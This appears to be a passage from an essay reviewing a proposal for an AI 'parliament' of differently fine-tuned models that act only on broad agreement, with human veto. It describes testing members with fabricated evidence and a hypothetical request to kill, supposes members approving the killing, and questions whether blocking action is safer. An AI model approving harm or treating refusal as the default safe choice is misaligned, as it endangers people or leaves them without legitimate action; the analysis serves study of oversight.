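They propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks. The members can only vote, and the parliament acts only when a large share of them agree. In their example, developers fine-tune three copies of GPT-4 to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results) and a defender of common-sense morality. The developers then show the members fabricated evidence that evolution is the only reason people believe early death is bad, and ask whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. The person is imaginary, but the members don't know this. If killing requires a unanimous vote,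 the parliament passes the test as long as one member refuses. Human overseers could also have a veto and replace members who vote badly.

The protection depends on the members making different mistakes. If each had a one-in-five chance of approving the killing, and their mistakes were independent, all three would approve it 0.8 per cent of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, the figure would be 20 per cent. Three copies of one model have learned from the same text, and giving them different outlooks may change them only superficially, as it did with the Llama model that played historical figures. Models from different developers would be better, though their training text also overlaps.

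The proposal also assumes that doing nothing is usually safer than acting. Dale and Saad accept that this is false in combat or on a motorway, but it can also be false of slower decisions. In 1791 the House of Commons voted 163 to 88 against William Wilberforce's bill to end the British slave trade. The Commons backed abolition in 1807 by 283 votes to 16, but a rule requiring unanimity would have blocked it.
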